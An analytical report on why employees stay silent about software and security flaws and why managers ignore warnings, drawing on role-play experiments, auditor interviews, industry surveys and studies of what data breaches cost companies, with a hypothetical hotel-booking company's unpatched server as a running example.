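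Students were more willing to report when they could place the fault on the supplier. Time pressure also helped, but only by strengthening the feeling that somebody ought to report and that it was the student's own duty. Park gives the standardised coefficients:

| Link in the model | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| "Somebody ought to report" → "it is my responsibility" | 0.61 |
| "It is my responsibility" → willingness to report | 0.49 |
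| Fault lies with supplier → "somebody ought to report" | 0.35 |
| Fault lies with supplier → willingness to report | 0.16 |
| Time pressure → "somebody ought to report" | 0.22 |
| Time pressure → "it is my responsibility" | 0.12 |

Blame affects willingness directly and through the two earlier judgements. The total is found by multiplying the coefficients along the indirect route and adding the direct effect:

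$$0.16 + (0.35 \times 0.61 \times 0.49) \approx 0.26.$$

The same calculation for time pressure gives about 0.12. In this experiment, being able to blame someone else had roughly twice the effect of a close deadline, though neither effect was large.

The idea of naming one owner for each server rested on the assumption that people would be blamed for staying silent, but in the experiment they could be blamed for reporting. An owner who was supposed to patch the old loyalty server seven months ago can't report its flaw without admitting a mistake, though an owner who inherited the server can. Naming owners is more likely to produce warnings if the company also promises not to punish people for reporting their own errors.

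### A bug nobody else has noticed

Another of Park's experiments used a scenario that resembles a security vulnerability more closely than a late project does. In *The Effect of IT Failure Impact and Personal Morality*, Park, Keil and Kim studied what happens when a single employee discovers a serious bug. The 155 students in the analysis imagined working either for a maker of radiation machines for cancer patients or for a firm whose software invests its clients' money. In the scenario, a week before release, they found a bug that could kill patients or bankrupt clients. It would affect either 99% of the people using the product or one in a billion.

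The scenario gave participants good reasons to keep quiet. They had not caused the bug and would face no personal liability for it. Their boss disliked hearing about bugs, and the company had fired people for reporting them. If they said nothing, nobody would ever know that they had found it. Park reports the average willingness to tell the boss in each version, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Share of people affected | Lethal radiation | Bankruptcy |
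|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6.26 | 5.89 |
| One in a billion | 5.14 | 4.71 |

Raising the share of victims by a factor of nearly a billion therefore raised willingness by only about 1.1 points. Average willingness was above the midpoint of the scale even for a bug that would almost certainly never hurt anyone. Perhaps the students didn't grasp how small one in a billion is. It seems more likely that many described what a good employee should do, which carries no risk on a questionnaire.

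Park also reports that the full model explained 51% of the variation in willingness, the highest figure in this group of experiments. Much of that comes from correlations between students' answers on the same questionnaire. The switch between 99% and one in a billion accounts for about 14% by itself, calculated from the published averages and spreads. It is also better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers assigned it at random, which they could not do with a feeling of responsibility.

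Students who rated themselves as more moral were more willing to report, while those who were generally more talkative were not significantly more willing. The morality result calls for some caution, because people who give flattering answers about their character will probably also give flattering answers about whether they would report a bug. The morality scale also included "I respect authority", and an employee who respects authority might well obey a boss who doesn't want to hear about bugs.

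### When responsible people were more reluctant

Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016), in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*, repeated the 2001 experiment almost exactly. Participants who thought somebody ought to report the bad news again felt more responsible for doing so, though only for reports inside the company. But the most important result was reversed, as participants who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command, whereas in 2001 they had been less reluctant.

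Two other results from 2001 did not replicate. Participants who saw the project as riskier were not reliably more likely to think that somebody ought to report its status, and seeing more wrongdoing had no significant effect on how responsible they felt. Petter and colleagues suggest that company scandals, and the laws passed in response, may have made people more sensitive to wrongdoing. That could explain why varying the amount of wrongdoing made less difference, but not why people who felt responsible would avoid telling their boss.

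The reversal may have occurred because people who feel responsible for a problem try to fix it before they tell anyone. Park makes a similar argument about employees at fault, who may delay a report while they work on a solution. An engineer who takes the forgotten server seriously might spend three weekends trying to patch it without breaking the accounting link, and tell nobody. The replication's result does not confirm this explanation, and the reversal could also be due to chance.

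Park's data give another reason to doubt the link. In the model, the belief that somebody ought to report affects willingness to report only by making people feel responsible. In the late-project experiment, however, willingness correlated more strongly with that belief (0.66) than with felt responsibility (0.50). When the belief is held constant, the correlation between responsibility and willingness drops to about 0.17. The equivalent figure in the bug experiment is about 0.43, which fits the model much better.

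Feeling responsible had a fairly strong positive link with willingness to report in one experiment, a weak one in another, and a negative one in the replication. More consistently, people who think somebody ought to report have felt more responsible for doing so. A company that tells its staff "security is everyone's responsibility" can't assume it will hear more warnings as a result.

### Managers who don't listen

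Fewer experiments have studied the deaf effect, a term researchers coined after auditors said in interviews that managers had ignored their warnings. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* treats it as a possible reason companies keep failing projects going for so long. The experiments reverse the roles, so the participant runs the project and someone else brings the bad news.

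In *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors*, 93 postgraduate accounting students at a Belgian university each played the owner of a computer project at an insurance company. An internal auditor, Mr Johnson, reported serious problems and recommended a change of course. Half of the scenarios described Johnson as a trusted partner who helped projects succeed, and the rest as a policeman who embarrassed project owners. The researchers also varied how strongly top management supported the auditors, and asked participants whether they would continue as planned.

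Top management's support made no significant difference overall. It helped when Johnson was an opponent, but it may have done harm when he was a partner. Perhaps a manager who already trusts a colleague resents the hint that he has to listen. If so, a chief executive's loud backing would help a security team mainly when other departments dislike it.

This result is fragile. Only 78 students returned usable answers, about 20 for each of the four versions, and they had an average of three months of work experience. The scenario also described the hostile Johnson, in capital letters, as an "OPPONENT WHO IS NOT TO BE TRUSTED", so participants who ignored him were doing roughly what the instructions suggested.

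The same work summarises earlier experiments in which managers paid more attention to messengers who were credible and to those whose job included giving such warnings. Nuijten and colleagues found that managers also listened more to an auditor they saw as a partner. Their results were consistent between students and working professionals, which gives some reassurance about using students in these experiments. The findings also suggest that the booking company's engineer is in a weak position, since nobody has given her the job of finding forgotten servers. Managers might pay more attention to the same warning if it came from the security team.

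A warning can also stall after the first report if a manager ignores it. In *Will They Report It?*, Sajeev and Crnkovic (2012) gave a similar test to 37 graduate students on a software development course, 70% of whom had work experience. The students were very likely to report critical information to their immediate supervisor, but were undecided about taking it higher if the supervisor ignored it. The sample was small, but these students were much closer to working software engineers than the business undergraduates were. If real engineers behave the same way, one unresponsive manager can be enough to keep a warning from everyone higher up.

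### From a late project to an unpatched server

None of these experiments on software used a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The bug in Park's scenario comes closest, but it would cause harm without an attacker. Students were also told exactly how many people the bug would harm, whereas the engineer with the forgotten server has to estimate the danger herself.

The participants had no job to lose, even when the scenario said they did, and they knew researchers would read their answers. Both probably made them sound braver than they would be at work. In the late-project experiment, the average willingness to report immediately was 5.31 out of 7, which is surprisingly high for people expected to show the mum effect. The experiments therefore can't show how often engineers stay silent, but they are better at showing which conditions make silence more likely, because participants in every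 version had the same reasons to overstate their willingness to report. Even so, the experiments probably understate the effect of career risks, because those risks were imaginary.

Security failures also differ from late projects in their timing. A project that is due in a month will be visibly late in a month, so an employee who hides the problem gains only a short delay. A vulnerability has no date by which it must be discovered. Attackers may never use it, or may use it after the engineer has moved to another company, and in either case she faces no consequences for staying silent. The experiment on time pressure compared deadlines of one and twelve months, and students rated even the longer one as fairly urgent, at about 5.1 out of 7. It therefore provides little evidence about problems that may never come to light. The work on information asymmetry is more relevant, and it suggests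 that people judge bad news differently when they can keep it hidden.

Most of these differences suggest that engineers would be less willing to report a vulnerability than students were to report a late project. Blame could make engineers more willing, because many vulnerabilities come from an outside supplier's code, and students found it easier to report a supplier's mistake. But the supplier of the booking company's web software published a patch seven months ago, so whoever should have installed it is now at fault. A direct test would give every participant the same unpatched server and vary only whether an audit was certain to find the missing patch within a month.

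## What engineers, auditors and security staff say

Unlike the students in those role-plays, the people interviewed for *Blowing the Whistle* (Keil, 1998) had real jobs to lose. They were information-systems auditors, who check a company's computer projects and report problems to its managers. In an earlier survey, auditors gave an average rating of 4.13 out of 5 to the statement that their role included detecting and reporting runaway projects. Keil held 42 telephone interviews, each about one software project, and asked about whistleblowing in about 30 of them.

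### "Career suicide"

Many of the auditors were reluctant to speak up. One said that telling an executive vice-president to kill a favourite project would "probably be career suicide". Another had once blown the whistle and ended up unemployed, and wouldn't risk it again with a house and a family to support. This auditor told a manager how badly the project was going, but the manager replied that the work had to be done, and the auditor was unwilling to go to the next level alone. Similarly, some of the graduate students expected to tell a supervisor but were undecided about going any higher.

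Others did speak up. One audit manager believed that a new system could crash the company's core business processes, and considered resigning before raising the problem. The case went to the board, which cancelled the project. The manager gave much of the credit to the support of senior executives and the audit director. Outside auditors risked less personally because they depended less on the company. One outside team told the chief information officer and the finance chief that it would walk out unless things changed, which a salaried engineer could do only by giving up their job.

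Speaking up often achieved little. One auditor wrote report after report and took them as high in the organization as possible. Managers then took the auditor to lunch, thanked them and said they were no longer needed. Another had never seen an internal audit report stop a computer project, and thought managers might listen only if other departments agreed with the auditors.

A third auditor had a less sinister explanation. Executives had doubted a warning because the head of information systems, the operations manager and the project manager had all reassured them. All three probably had a stake in the project, so the executives should have given the managers' agreement much less weight than agreement among three outsiders.

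Keil did not count how many auditors spoke up and how many kept quiet. His sample could not have supported such a count, because he drew it from 75 auditors who had answered a postal survey and volunteered for more questions. One auditor supplied at least five of the published extracts. Nobody interviewed the managers. The ignored warnings in these interviews are ones the auditors still believed were right, and an auditor who had once raised a false alarm had little reason to choose that project to talk about.

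### Four kinds of organisation

Keil and his co-author Daniel Robey then crossed the mum effect with the deaf effect, which gave them four types of organisation:

| | Managers act on bad news | Managers ignore bad news |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff report bad news** | Healthy | Ostrich |
| **Staff hide bad news** | Cover-up | Deaf-dumb-blind |

If the hotel-booking company is a cover-up organisation, its CISO would patch the forgotten server if told about it, but the engineer's colleagues protect one another and don't report it. If it is an ostrich organisation, the CISO has received four tickets about the server and closed them all without patching it.

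A chief executive may find it hard to tell which type of organisation they run, because very few warnings reach the top of a cover-up organisation or of a healthy one in a year when little is wrong. An organisation may also change type. Keil and Robey expected auditors in an ostrich organisation to grow cynical, and cynical auditors eventually stop writing reports, which would turn the organisation into the deaf-dumb-blind type. A single company can contain several types. One auditor's company had some departments that encouraged auditors to point out problems and others that "just don't even want to know".

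The interviews don't show how common each type is, but one suggests a practical way of moving between them. An auditor described working with a project manager whose project was out of control, but whose own boss had set the deadline. The project manager could hardly tell the boss that the deadline was impossible, so the auditors offered to say it instead and be "the ugly people". The boss still heard the bad news, but from people whose next pay rise didn't depend on him. The same auditor thought it had helped to act as "a team player instead of a policeman", a contrast that the Belgian experiment with Mr Johnson later tested.

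### Status reports that are too cheerful

Staff can also file every report on time and still leave managers misinformed. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014), an article for executives in the *MIT Sloan Management Review*, popularized the figure that software project managers bias 60% of their status reports. The figure appears to come from *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007). According to a passage from the 2014 article that Shyam (2014) reposted, the sample was 56 experienced project managers, and the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic.

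Out of 100 reports, then, 40 would be unbiased, more than 40 too optimistic and fewer than 20 too pessimistic. The pessimistic ones matter for the deaf effect because an executive who has learned that some managers exaggerate their troubles, perhaps to win more time or money, has some reason to discount the next warning.

Fifty-six people is a small sample for a claim about a whole profession. The 2014 article says the researchers "reviewed the records" of these managers, which leaves unclear how anyone decided that a report was biased. If the managers judged their own reports, the true share could well be higher. Project managers also have to report something every week or month and can slant it, whereas nobody asks the booking company's engineer for a weekly report on forgotten servers.

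Sending in auditors can backfire. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) describes projects where staff saw the auditors' questions as unfair and became defensive in their reports. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and asked more questions, which made the staff more defensive. According to Carrier Management, the article drew on 14 studies of IT projects, one of them about state government managers who answered to an oversight board. Putting a powerful executive in charge may not help either. Kelly's *Inconvenient Truths of Project Status Reporting* quotes the 2014 article's finding that subordinates are less inclined to report accurately to a stronger sponsor or project leader.

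### A survey of 280 British engineers

The most quoted evidence about software engineers comes from Engprax's *75% of software engineers faced retaliation last time they report wrongdoing* (2023). Engprax is a Scottish company that sells software audits and investigations. The polling firm Survation questioned 280 software engineers on 25 October 2023, and 53% said they had suspected wrongdoing at work. Computer Weekly's *Software engineers worry about speaking out* puts the number who had reported wrongdoing to their employers at 116. The 75% is a share of those 116, so about 87 engineers said they had faced retaliation.

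The headline leaves out how many people reported what they suspected. If 53% of 280 is about 148 people, and 116 of them made a report, then 78% spoke up. Some may only have mentioned the problem to a team leader, and people probably remember speaking up better than staying silent. But on these figures, what happened after a report was a bigger problem than a shortage of reports.

Engprax also gives reasons for silence. Among engineers who did not report, 59% feared retaliation from management and 44% from colleagues. These percentages seem to describe only 32 people, since 148 minus 116 is 32, and 19 and 14 out of 32 round to 59% and 44%. With a group that small, the margin of error on the 59% is about 17 percentage points either way.

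Engprax estimates from this result that about 145,000 engineers in the UK faced retaliation the last time they reported wrongdoing. The 87 people are 31% of the sample of 280, so the estimate assumes that the country has roughly 467,000 software engineers. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 120,000 to 170,000. The estimate also depends on the sample resembling the rest of the profession, and that is uncertain. Engprax describes its separate poll of British adults as nationally representative, but doesn't say the same of its sample of engineers.

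People with a grievance may also have been more likely to answer. If engineers who had suffered for reporting were twice as likely to take part as those who had reported without trouble, a true rate of 60% would appear as 75% (120 of every 160 answers). The survey is also biased in the other direction, because it covers working engineers and so misses anyone who lost their job for reporting and left the profession. The figure of 145,000 is best read as a sign that the problem is common rather than as a count of victims.

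The categories were also very broad. Wrongdoing included negligence and breaches of professional standards, but also bribery, discrimination and damage to the environment. Leaving a server unpatched might count as negligence, but nobody knows how many of the 116 reports involved security. Retaliation ranged from dismissal and bullying to "being treated differently", which could mean anything from losing a promotion to coldness from colleagues. Nobody checked whether the engineers' suspicions were correct.

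For a rough comparison, Outten & Golden's *Trust @Work* (2026) reports that, in a survey of more than 1,000 Americans, 22% had witnessed unethical or illegal conduct at work, and fear of the consequences would stop 33% from reporting it. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, also has an interest in the subject. It is much easier to suspect wrongdoing than to witness it, so the gap between 22% and 53% doesn't show that software engineers see more of it than other people.

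Junade Ali, who led the British study, concluded that companies need lasting systems of scrutiny so that they don't have to rely on people speaking up. That is a reasonable reading of the results, although Engprax sells roughly the kind of system he recommends.

### Security staff and the breaches they keep quiet

Surveys of security staff are larger and more recent, but most concern breaches that have already happened. The newest is Bitdefender's *AI Risks, Breach Suppression, and Data Sovereignty Emerge as Defining Themes* (2026). Bitdefender, which sells security software, paid the research firm Censuswide to question 1,201 IT and security professionals in six countries between April and June 2026. Of those whose organisation had suffered an incident or breach in the past year, 55.2% said someone had told them to keep it confidential even though they believed the authorities should know.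 In the United States the figure was 68.6%. Managers and junior staff gave similar answers.

In the Bitdefender blog post *Why Are So Many Security Professionals Keeping Breaches Quiet?*, Sussman (2026) adds that only about half of the respondents had experienced an incident. So the 55.2% is about 330 people, or 28% of everyone surveyed. Some of them may have been wrong about the law, since not every breach has to be reported to the authorities. Others may have received an ordinary instruction not to discuss an investigation until the company's lawyers had decided what to disclose.

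Bitdefender's claim that the result is part of a sharp rise from 42% in 2023 is doubtful. Security Magazine's *Over 40% of cybersecurity teams told to keep breaches confidential* (2023) shows that the first survey covered only about 400people, all at companies with at least 1,000 employees, whereas the later surveys included companies with as few as 500. The first survey also included Spain instead of Singapore, which had the highest rate in 2025, at 75.7%. If each country had an equal share of the 2025 sample, removing Singapore would lower the overall figure from 57.6% to about 54%, which explains only a small part of the rise. A bigger problem is that Bitdefender (2025) described the 57.6% as a share of everyone surveyed. If that is right, the comparable figure for 2026 is 28% and the rate has halved. The plateau that Sussman describes may be real if the description was a mistake.

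In the 2023 survey, 42% of respondents said they had been told to keep a breach quiet, but only 30% said they had done so. People probably under-report their own part in a cover-up, but some of those told to keep quiet evidently refused.

Senior security staff also stay silent. VikingCloud, which sells security and compliance services, surveyed 200 security leaders, all directors or above. According to IT Brew's *Nearly half of cyber leaders claim they’ve hidden a material cybersecurity incident* (2025), 48% had failed to report a material incident to their board and executives in the past year, and 86% of those had done so more than once. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the leading reasons were fear of financial or reputational harm if the incident became public (44%) and fear that the board would punish them instead of helping (40%).

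The booking company's engineer may therefore take her warning to a CISO who is afraid of their own boss. SC Media's *Survey finds half of cyber leaders withhold breach reports* mentions legal experts who thought the study too narrow, partly because it didn't say how large the companies were or whether US disclosure rules applied to them. "Material" has a legal meaning for companies listed on an American stock exchange, but a director at a private company may use the word loosely for any bad incident.

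### Releasing code with known flaws

Whether companies release software that they know to be vulnerable is a closer measure of ignored warnings than breaches, which come too late to be very informative. Checkmarx's *95% of CISOs Pressured to Suppress or Delay Compliance-Related Security Issues* (2026) reports that 75% of organisations knowingly release vulnerable software, down from 81% a year earlier. Checkmarx sells tools that find and fix flaws in code. Censuswide carried out this survey as well, questioning 2,350 CISOs, security managers and developers in 14 countries in March 2026.

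*Knowingly* means that the flaw was noticed and somebody then decided to go ahead. *Survey Surfaces Depth of DevSecOps Crisis in the Age of AI*, a news report on the same survey, explains that the 75% combines people who answered "often" with those who answered "sometimes". The top reason was a belief that existing defences would contain the danger, which is sometimes correct. Another 27% had a deadline to meet, and 30% hoped that nobody would find the flaw, which is harder to defend.

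Checkmarx's *The Future of Application Security in the Era of AI* also compares companies by how much of their code AI wrote. Those with the least AI-written code released known flaws at a rate of 14%, and those with the most at 47%. This must be a stricter measure than the 75%, since every group falls below that figure. Checkmarx treats the pattern as a danger of AI-written code, but companies in a hurry may both use more AI-written code and release more known flaws.

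The 95% in the title of Checkmarx's announcement needs more caution. It is the share of CISOs who felt pressure to suppress or delay a compliance-related security issue, half of them only occasionally. Splunk, which sells security-monitoring software, asked a similar question for *CISOs Gain Influence in the C-Suite and Boardrooms Worldwide* (2025), and only 21% of CISOs said they had been pressured not to report a compliance issue. Splunk's survey was about 20 months older, but the share of CISOs under pressure can hardly have more than quadrupled in that time.

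The wording probably explains most of the gap. A chief executive who asks whether an issue can wait until after Thursday's launch is pressing for a delay, but isn't telling anyone to hide the issue. A CISO could truthfully answer yes to Checkmarx and no to Splunk about the same conversation. If so, orders to keep quiet are much less common than requests to wait. The requests may do as much damage, because a deferred flaw is put behind other work.

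Splunk also found that 59% of CISOs said they would become whistleblowers if their organisation ignored compliance requirements. Like the students, they were predicting their own behaviour. Splunk's *The CISO Report* (2026) found that 78% of CISOs worried about their own liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year before. That worry could lead a CISO to put every warning on record or to make sure that few warnings exist.

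### Fear compared with lack of time

In interviews, developers describe more ordinary obstacles. For *DASP* (2022), Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues interviewed 19 engineers and nine security specialists about what leads developers to adopt secure practices. They sorted the answers using a model from behavioural science in which people act only if they have the ability, the opportunity and enough motivation. They identified 33 influences.

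The paper illustrates its categories with seven examples from the interviews. One is the skill to understand an attack and apply a patch, and another is the skill to discuss an incident with everyone it affects. Opportunity includes time, suitable tools and colleagues who already take security seriously. Motivation includes the frustration developers feel when managers don't support them in prioritizing security over other tasks. Larios-Vargas and colleagues also report that developers under deadline pressure to deliver features usually leave security until the last stages, when problems cost more to fix, and often ignore it unless an employer or customer insists.

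None of the seven examples mentions punishment for reporting a flaw. This is weak evidence that fear is rare, because the researchers asked why developers do or don't work securely, not why they might hide a problem. They also recruited the engineers from their own industry contacts, so those engineers may have had better employers than average. The British survey had the opposite bias, because it asked about wrongdoing and retaliation. Most of the engineers who stayed silent mentioned retaliation. To compare fear with lack of time, knowledge or authority, researchers would have to ask the same engineers about the same unrepaired flaw and let them give any reason.

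Checkmarx's survey is a little more relevant because it covers both penalties and practical obstacles. In it, 37% of developers said that failing to fix a flaw came up in their performance reviews. Similar shares complained of unclear guidance (38%), feedback that arrived too late (38%) and tools that raised trivial alarms (37%). A developer who faces both the penalty and these obstacles has a reason not to report a new flaw, and also has trouble telling which of the reported flaws matter.

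The same data also show that responsibility is unclear. About 27% of CISOs and developers said that their organisation had standard rules for AI-written code, but only 12% of application security managers said the same. Checkmarx concludes that people inside the same organisation disagree about what is happening there, but that follows only if the three groups worked for the same companies. If they did, many developers are relying on rules that the managers responsible for application security don't think exist.

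Fear and lack of time can also lead to each other. Sánchez-Gordón and Akbar cite research by Greiler and colleagues, which found that some developers stop speaking up and put less into their work to cope with persistent problems. A developer who stops mentioning old servers after a year without time to fix any of them could truthfully tick "too busy" in one survey and "afraid of management" in another.

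There is much less research on what happens after someone gives a warning. Hunt and Ferrario (2022) reviewed the software engineering literature on whistleblowing and found that researchers treat reporting as a matter of individual morals and seldom study whether it works. They consider this focus on the individual a poor fit for software. At the booking company, for instance, one person found the server, another owns it and a third controls the budget. Interviews held years later can't settle whether the engineer's warning was correct, because by then everyone knows whether the records leaked. The company's ticket system would be better evidence because it shows what she wrote and who closed the ticket before anyone knew the outcome.

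## What breaches cost companies and their managers

Whoever closes the engineer's ticket about the forgotten server may expect a breach to do little harm to the company and even less to them personally. If breaches usually ruined companies and ended careers, incentives would be a poor explanation for ignored warnings. The hotel-booking company refused its repair programme because a breach would cost it only $4m, but would have agreed if the cost were $12.5m. Share prices, public records and insurance claims give some idea of which figure is more realistic.

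### What happens to the share price

When a listed company announces a breach, investors guess what it will cost, including lost customers and lawsuits that may take years, and the share price adjusts. Because the price might have moved that day anyway, an event study compares the share's actual return with the return expected from how the rest of the market moved.

The researcher first takes a period well before the announcement and estimates how the share normally moves with the market:

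$$R = \alpha + \beta R_m,$$

where $R$ is the share's daily return and $R_m$ is the market's. Suppose $\alpha$ is zero and $\beta$ is 1.2, so the share usually rises by 1.2% when the market rises by 1%. If the market rises by 1% on the day of the announcement and the share falls by 0.5%, the abnormal return is −0.5% − 1.2% = −1.7%. Adding up the abnormal returns for several days around the announcement gives the estimated effect of the news.

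Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, applied this method to attacks in which outsiders obtained personal information. They collected 307 attacks on 224 listed American companies between 2005 and 2017. For 165 of these attacks, they had share prices and a dated news report, and there was no merger or earnings announcement at the same time that could also have moved the share price.

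The average abnormal return was −0.84% over three days and −1.10% over both five and eleven days, so the shares had not recovered a week after the announcement. For the average company in the sample, worth about $59bn, a 0.84% fall is a loss of $495m, but a chief executive may see it as an ordinary bad day on the stock market.

Investors reacted mainly to the loss of financial information, such as bank details or social security numbers. Kamiya and colleagues found an average three-day return of −1.09% for the 118 attacks that exposed such information. The average for the other 47 attacks was −0.23%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two groups' three-day returns was statistically significant only after they adjusted for industry and year.

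They also added up the known costs of 21 attacks, including investigations, repairs and legal penalties. These costs explained less than 7% of the fall in the companies' market value. The rest may reflect lost reputation, or investors deciding that the companies were riskier than they had thought. The losses in this sample are larger than usual, however, because the researchers chose only attacks after which the share price fell.

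How long the damage lasts is less clear. Warwick Business School's *Bosses more likely than rivals to receive pay rise after cyber attack* describes a study of 41 breached companies in which the reaction disappeared after two days. ISS-Corporate's *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2026) covers 176 incidents from 2022 to 2024 and argues that shareholders suffer lasting harm. ISS-Corporate sells risk data to companies, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

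Event studies are badly suited to showing whether a breach permanently lowers a company's share price. Suppose each share moves by about 2% a day for reasons specific to that company. Over three days, an average across 165 companies has a standard error of about 0.27 percentage points, so a fall of 0.84% is detectable. Over a year, an average across 176 companies has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a permanent loss of 1% could go undetected.

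Company accounts are more useful for measuring effects over longer periods. Kamiya's group matched companies that had lost financial information with similar companies that had not, and compared them over the three years before and after the attack. Sales growth fell by about 3.2 percentage points relative to the matched companies, mostly at large firms and retailers, though this result was only weakly statistically significant. Credit ratings fell by about a third of a notch. Return on assets, a measure of profitability, showed no clear change overall.

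### The typical breach and the average breach

Most companies have no share price to study. Sasha Romanosky, a policy researcher at RAND, instead studied 12,000 incidents from a private database that the firm Advisen had compiled for insurers. According to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016), a typical breach cost about $200,000, roughly what a typical company spent on information security in a year. Most incidents cost less than 0.4% of annual revenue.

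Romanosky compared this with an estimate that businesses lose 5% of revenue to fraud, and concluded that companies "lack a strong incentive" to spend more on security. He added that they might already be spending the right amount. But he counted only companies' own costs, so a company that spends the right amount for its shareholders could still be spending far too little to protect its customers.

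CISA's *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020) gives a median cost of $250,000 for the 921 incidents for which Romanosky had a cost. The mean was $7.84m, about 31 times as much. One incident cost $750m, a tenth of the total. Removing it would lower the mean to about $7.0m and hardly change the median.

The median better indicates what the next breach will probably cost, but a company deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the mean, because expected loss depends on the average cost. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which draws on a later version of the same database, puts the median loss for 2015 to 2024 at $603,000 and the mean at $14m.

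The difference would reverse the booking company's decision. Its repair programme costs $1m and cuts the yearly chance of a breach by eight percentage points. That saves $48,000 a year if a breach costs $603,000, far less than the programme's price, but $1.12m if a breach costs $14m, which makes the programme worth buying. The $14m figure is surely too high for a small booking company, because the database includes some of the world's largest firms. Still, a manager who plans only for the typical breach will spend too little.

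The largest recent dataset comes from insurers. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) analyses about 38,000 paid claims in the United States for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. The median cost was $83,000; a tenth of claims cost more than $920,000 and one in forty more than $5m. Verizon chose not to publish the mean, partly to stop AI models from repeating it, but said it had seven figures. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives a headline average of $4.99m, 60 times Verizon's median.

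| Source | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Romanosky's 921 incidents | $250,000 | $7.84m |
| Cyentia Institute, 2015–2024 | $603,000 | $14m |
| Verizon, 2019–2025 | $83,000 | At least $1m |
| IBM, 2026 | – | $4.99m |

These sources cover different incidents and use different averages. Public records miss many small breaches. Insurance claims include more of them but leave out uninsured losses, such as damage to a company's reputation. Verizon also excluded claims on which the insurer paid nothing, so the true median may be lower than $83,000.

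Breach costs are rising both in dollars and as a share of revenue. Verizon's median grew by 80% between 2019 and 2024, while consumer prices rose by about 23%. Cyentia estimates that the median loss rose from 0.08% of a company's annual revenue in 2008 to 0.65% in 2024. Romanosky's figures therefore look dated, but the typical breach still costs less than 1% of revenue.

### When a breach is not cheap

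Large companies lose more money in a breach than small ones, but a smaller share of their revenue. Verizon's median loss was $38,000 for companies with revenue below $25m and $283,000 for those above $250m. In the worst one in forty cases, the smaller companies lost more than 7% of revenue, while the larger ones lost more than $22m but less than 2% of revenue.

NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) found a similar difference in absolute losses. Among companies with at least $2bn in revenue, 24% of claims reached $5m, compared with 0.7% among smaller companies.

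Cyentia's worst cases are much worse than Verizon's. Its most expensive 5% of incidents cost more than the victim's annual revenue. Small companies probably get into public records mainly after terrible incidents, which would exaggerate the danger. Insurers also stop paying at the policy limit, but fewer than 1% of Verizon's claims reached one, so this can explain only a little of the gap.

A breach that bankrupts a company can cost its owners less than the total loss. If the booking company is worth $3m and a breach costs it $10m, the company goes bankrupt and its owners lose their $3m. Its creditors and customers bear the other $7m, so the owners have no financial reason to pay for protection against that part of the loss.

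The biggest losses often begin with ordinary weaknesses. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) examined the 103 largest incidents of 2015 to 2019, which cost a total of $18bn. The median loss was $47m, and five incidents cost more than $1bn each. Stolen passwords and known but unpatched vulnerabilities were among the common causes, as they were in smaller incidents. A very expensive breach could therefore start with the old, unpatched server that an engineer warns about.

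Some recent losses were very large. Marks & Spencer, a British retailer, told investors in May 2025 that a cyberattack would reduce its operating profit by about £300m, or roughly 2% of a year's sales, before insurance payouts and cost savings. Later that year, an attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9bn, including losses at suppliers and dealers.

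These cases show that breaches can be expensive, but not that ignoring warnings usually is. The attackers got into Marks & Spencer's systems by deceiving people, for example, so patching an old server would not have kept them out.

### Attacks that companies keep to themselves

A company can also avoid some of the cost by keeping a breach secret. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) studied how much companies conceal. Since outsiders can't observe a successfully hidden attack, they looked for attacks that companies had tried to hide but that came to light. In 2019 they studied insider trading at companies that had withheld news of cyberattacks.

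Researchers collected data on 276 cyberattacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. They counted an attack as withheld if the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it, and an outsider then revealed it. The outsider could be a customer whose card details had leaked, or the hacker. By this test, companies withheld 47 attacks and disclosed 143. The other 86 were immaterial, meaning too minor to matter to investors.

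The companies' shares fell by an average of 0.33% in the three days after news of an attack they had disclosed, and by 1.47% after news of one they had withheld. After a month, the falls were 0.72% and 3.56%. The researchers inferred that managers disclose the milder attacks and hide the more severe ones.

Investors might instead have been punishing the companies for hiding the attacks. Two measures that don't depend on share prices suggest the withheld attacks really were worse, but neither is strong evidence. A severity index from 0 to 10 averaged 4.92 for withheld attacks and 4.32 for disclosed ones. Companies' own damage estimates averaged 1.81% of their market value for withheld attacks and 0.62% for disclosed ones, but only 32 companies gave an estimate.

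The researchers then estimated how suspicious investors must be before a manager decides to disclose. Staying silent can also lower the share price, because investors pay less when they suspect a hidden attack. This discount equals the probability of a hidden attack times the average damage from one, which is 3.56% here. A manager does better to disclose if the attack would lower the share price by less than the discount.

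The researchers assumed that losses from disclosed attacks were spread evenly between zero and the largest loss that a manager would admit to. The average disclosed loss was 0.72%, so the largest would be twice that, or 1.44%. Investors' suspicion at the point where a manager is indifferent is therefore

$$\frac{2 \times 0.72\%}{3.56\%} \approx 0.40.$$

By this estimate, managers disclose an attack when investors already see about a 40% chance that the company is hiding one. Investors seldom have reason to be that suspicious, so staying silent is usually advantageous. The 40% figure describes investors' suspicion, not the share of attacks that companies hide.

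Concealment makes estimates of breach costs less reliable and can push them too low or too high. If companies hide the worst attacks, estimates based on disclosed attacks understate how much damage breaches do. But a hidden breach costs the company less than a public one, because customers don't leave and nobody sues, so the same estimates can overstate the average cost to companies. Suppose 60 public breaches cost companies $1m each and 40 hidden ones cost them $200,000 each. A researcher who sees only the public breaches will report an average of $1m, when the true average is $680,000.

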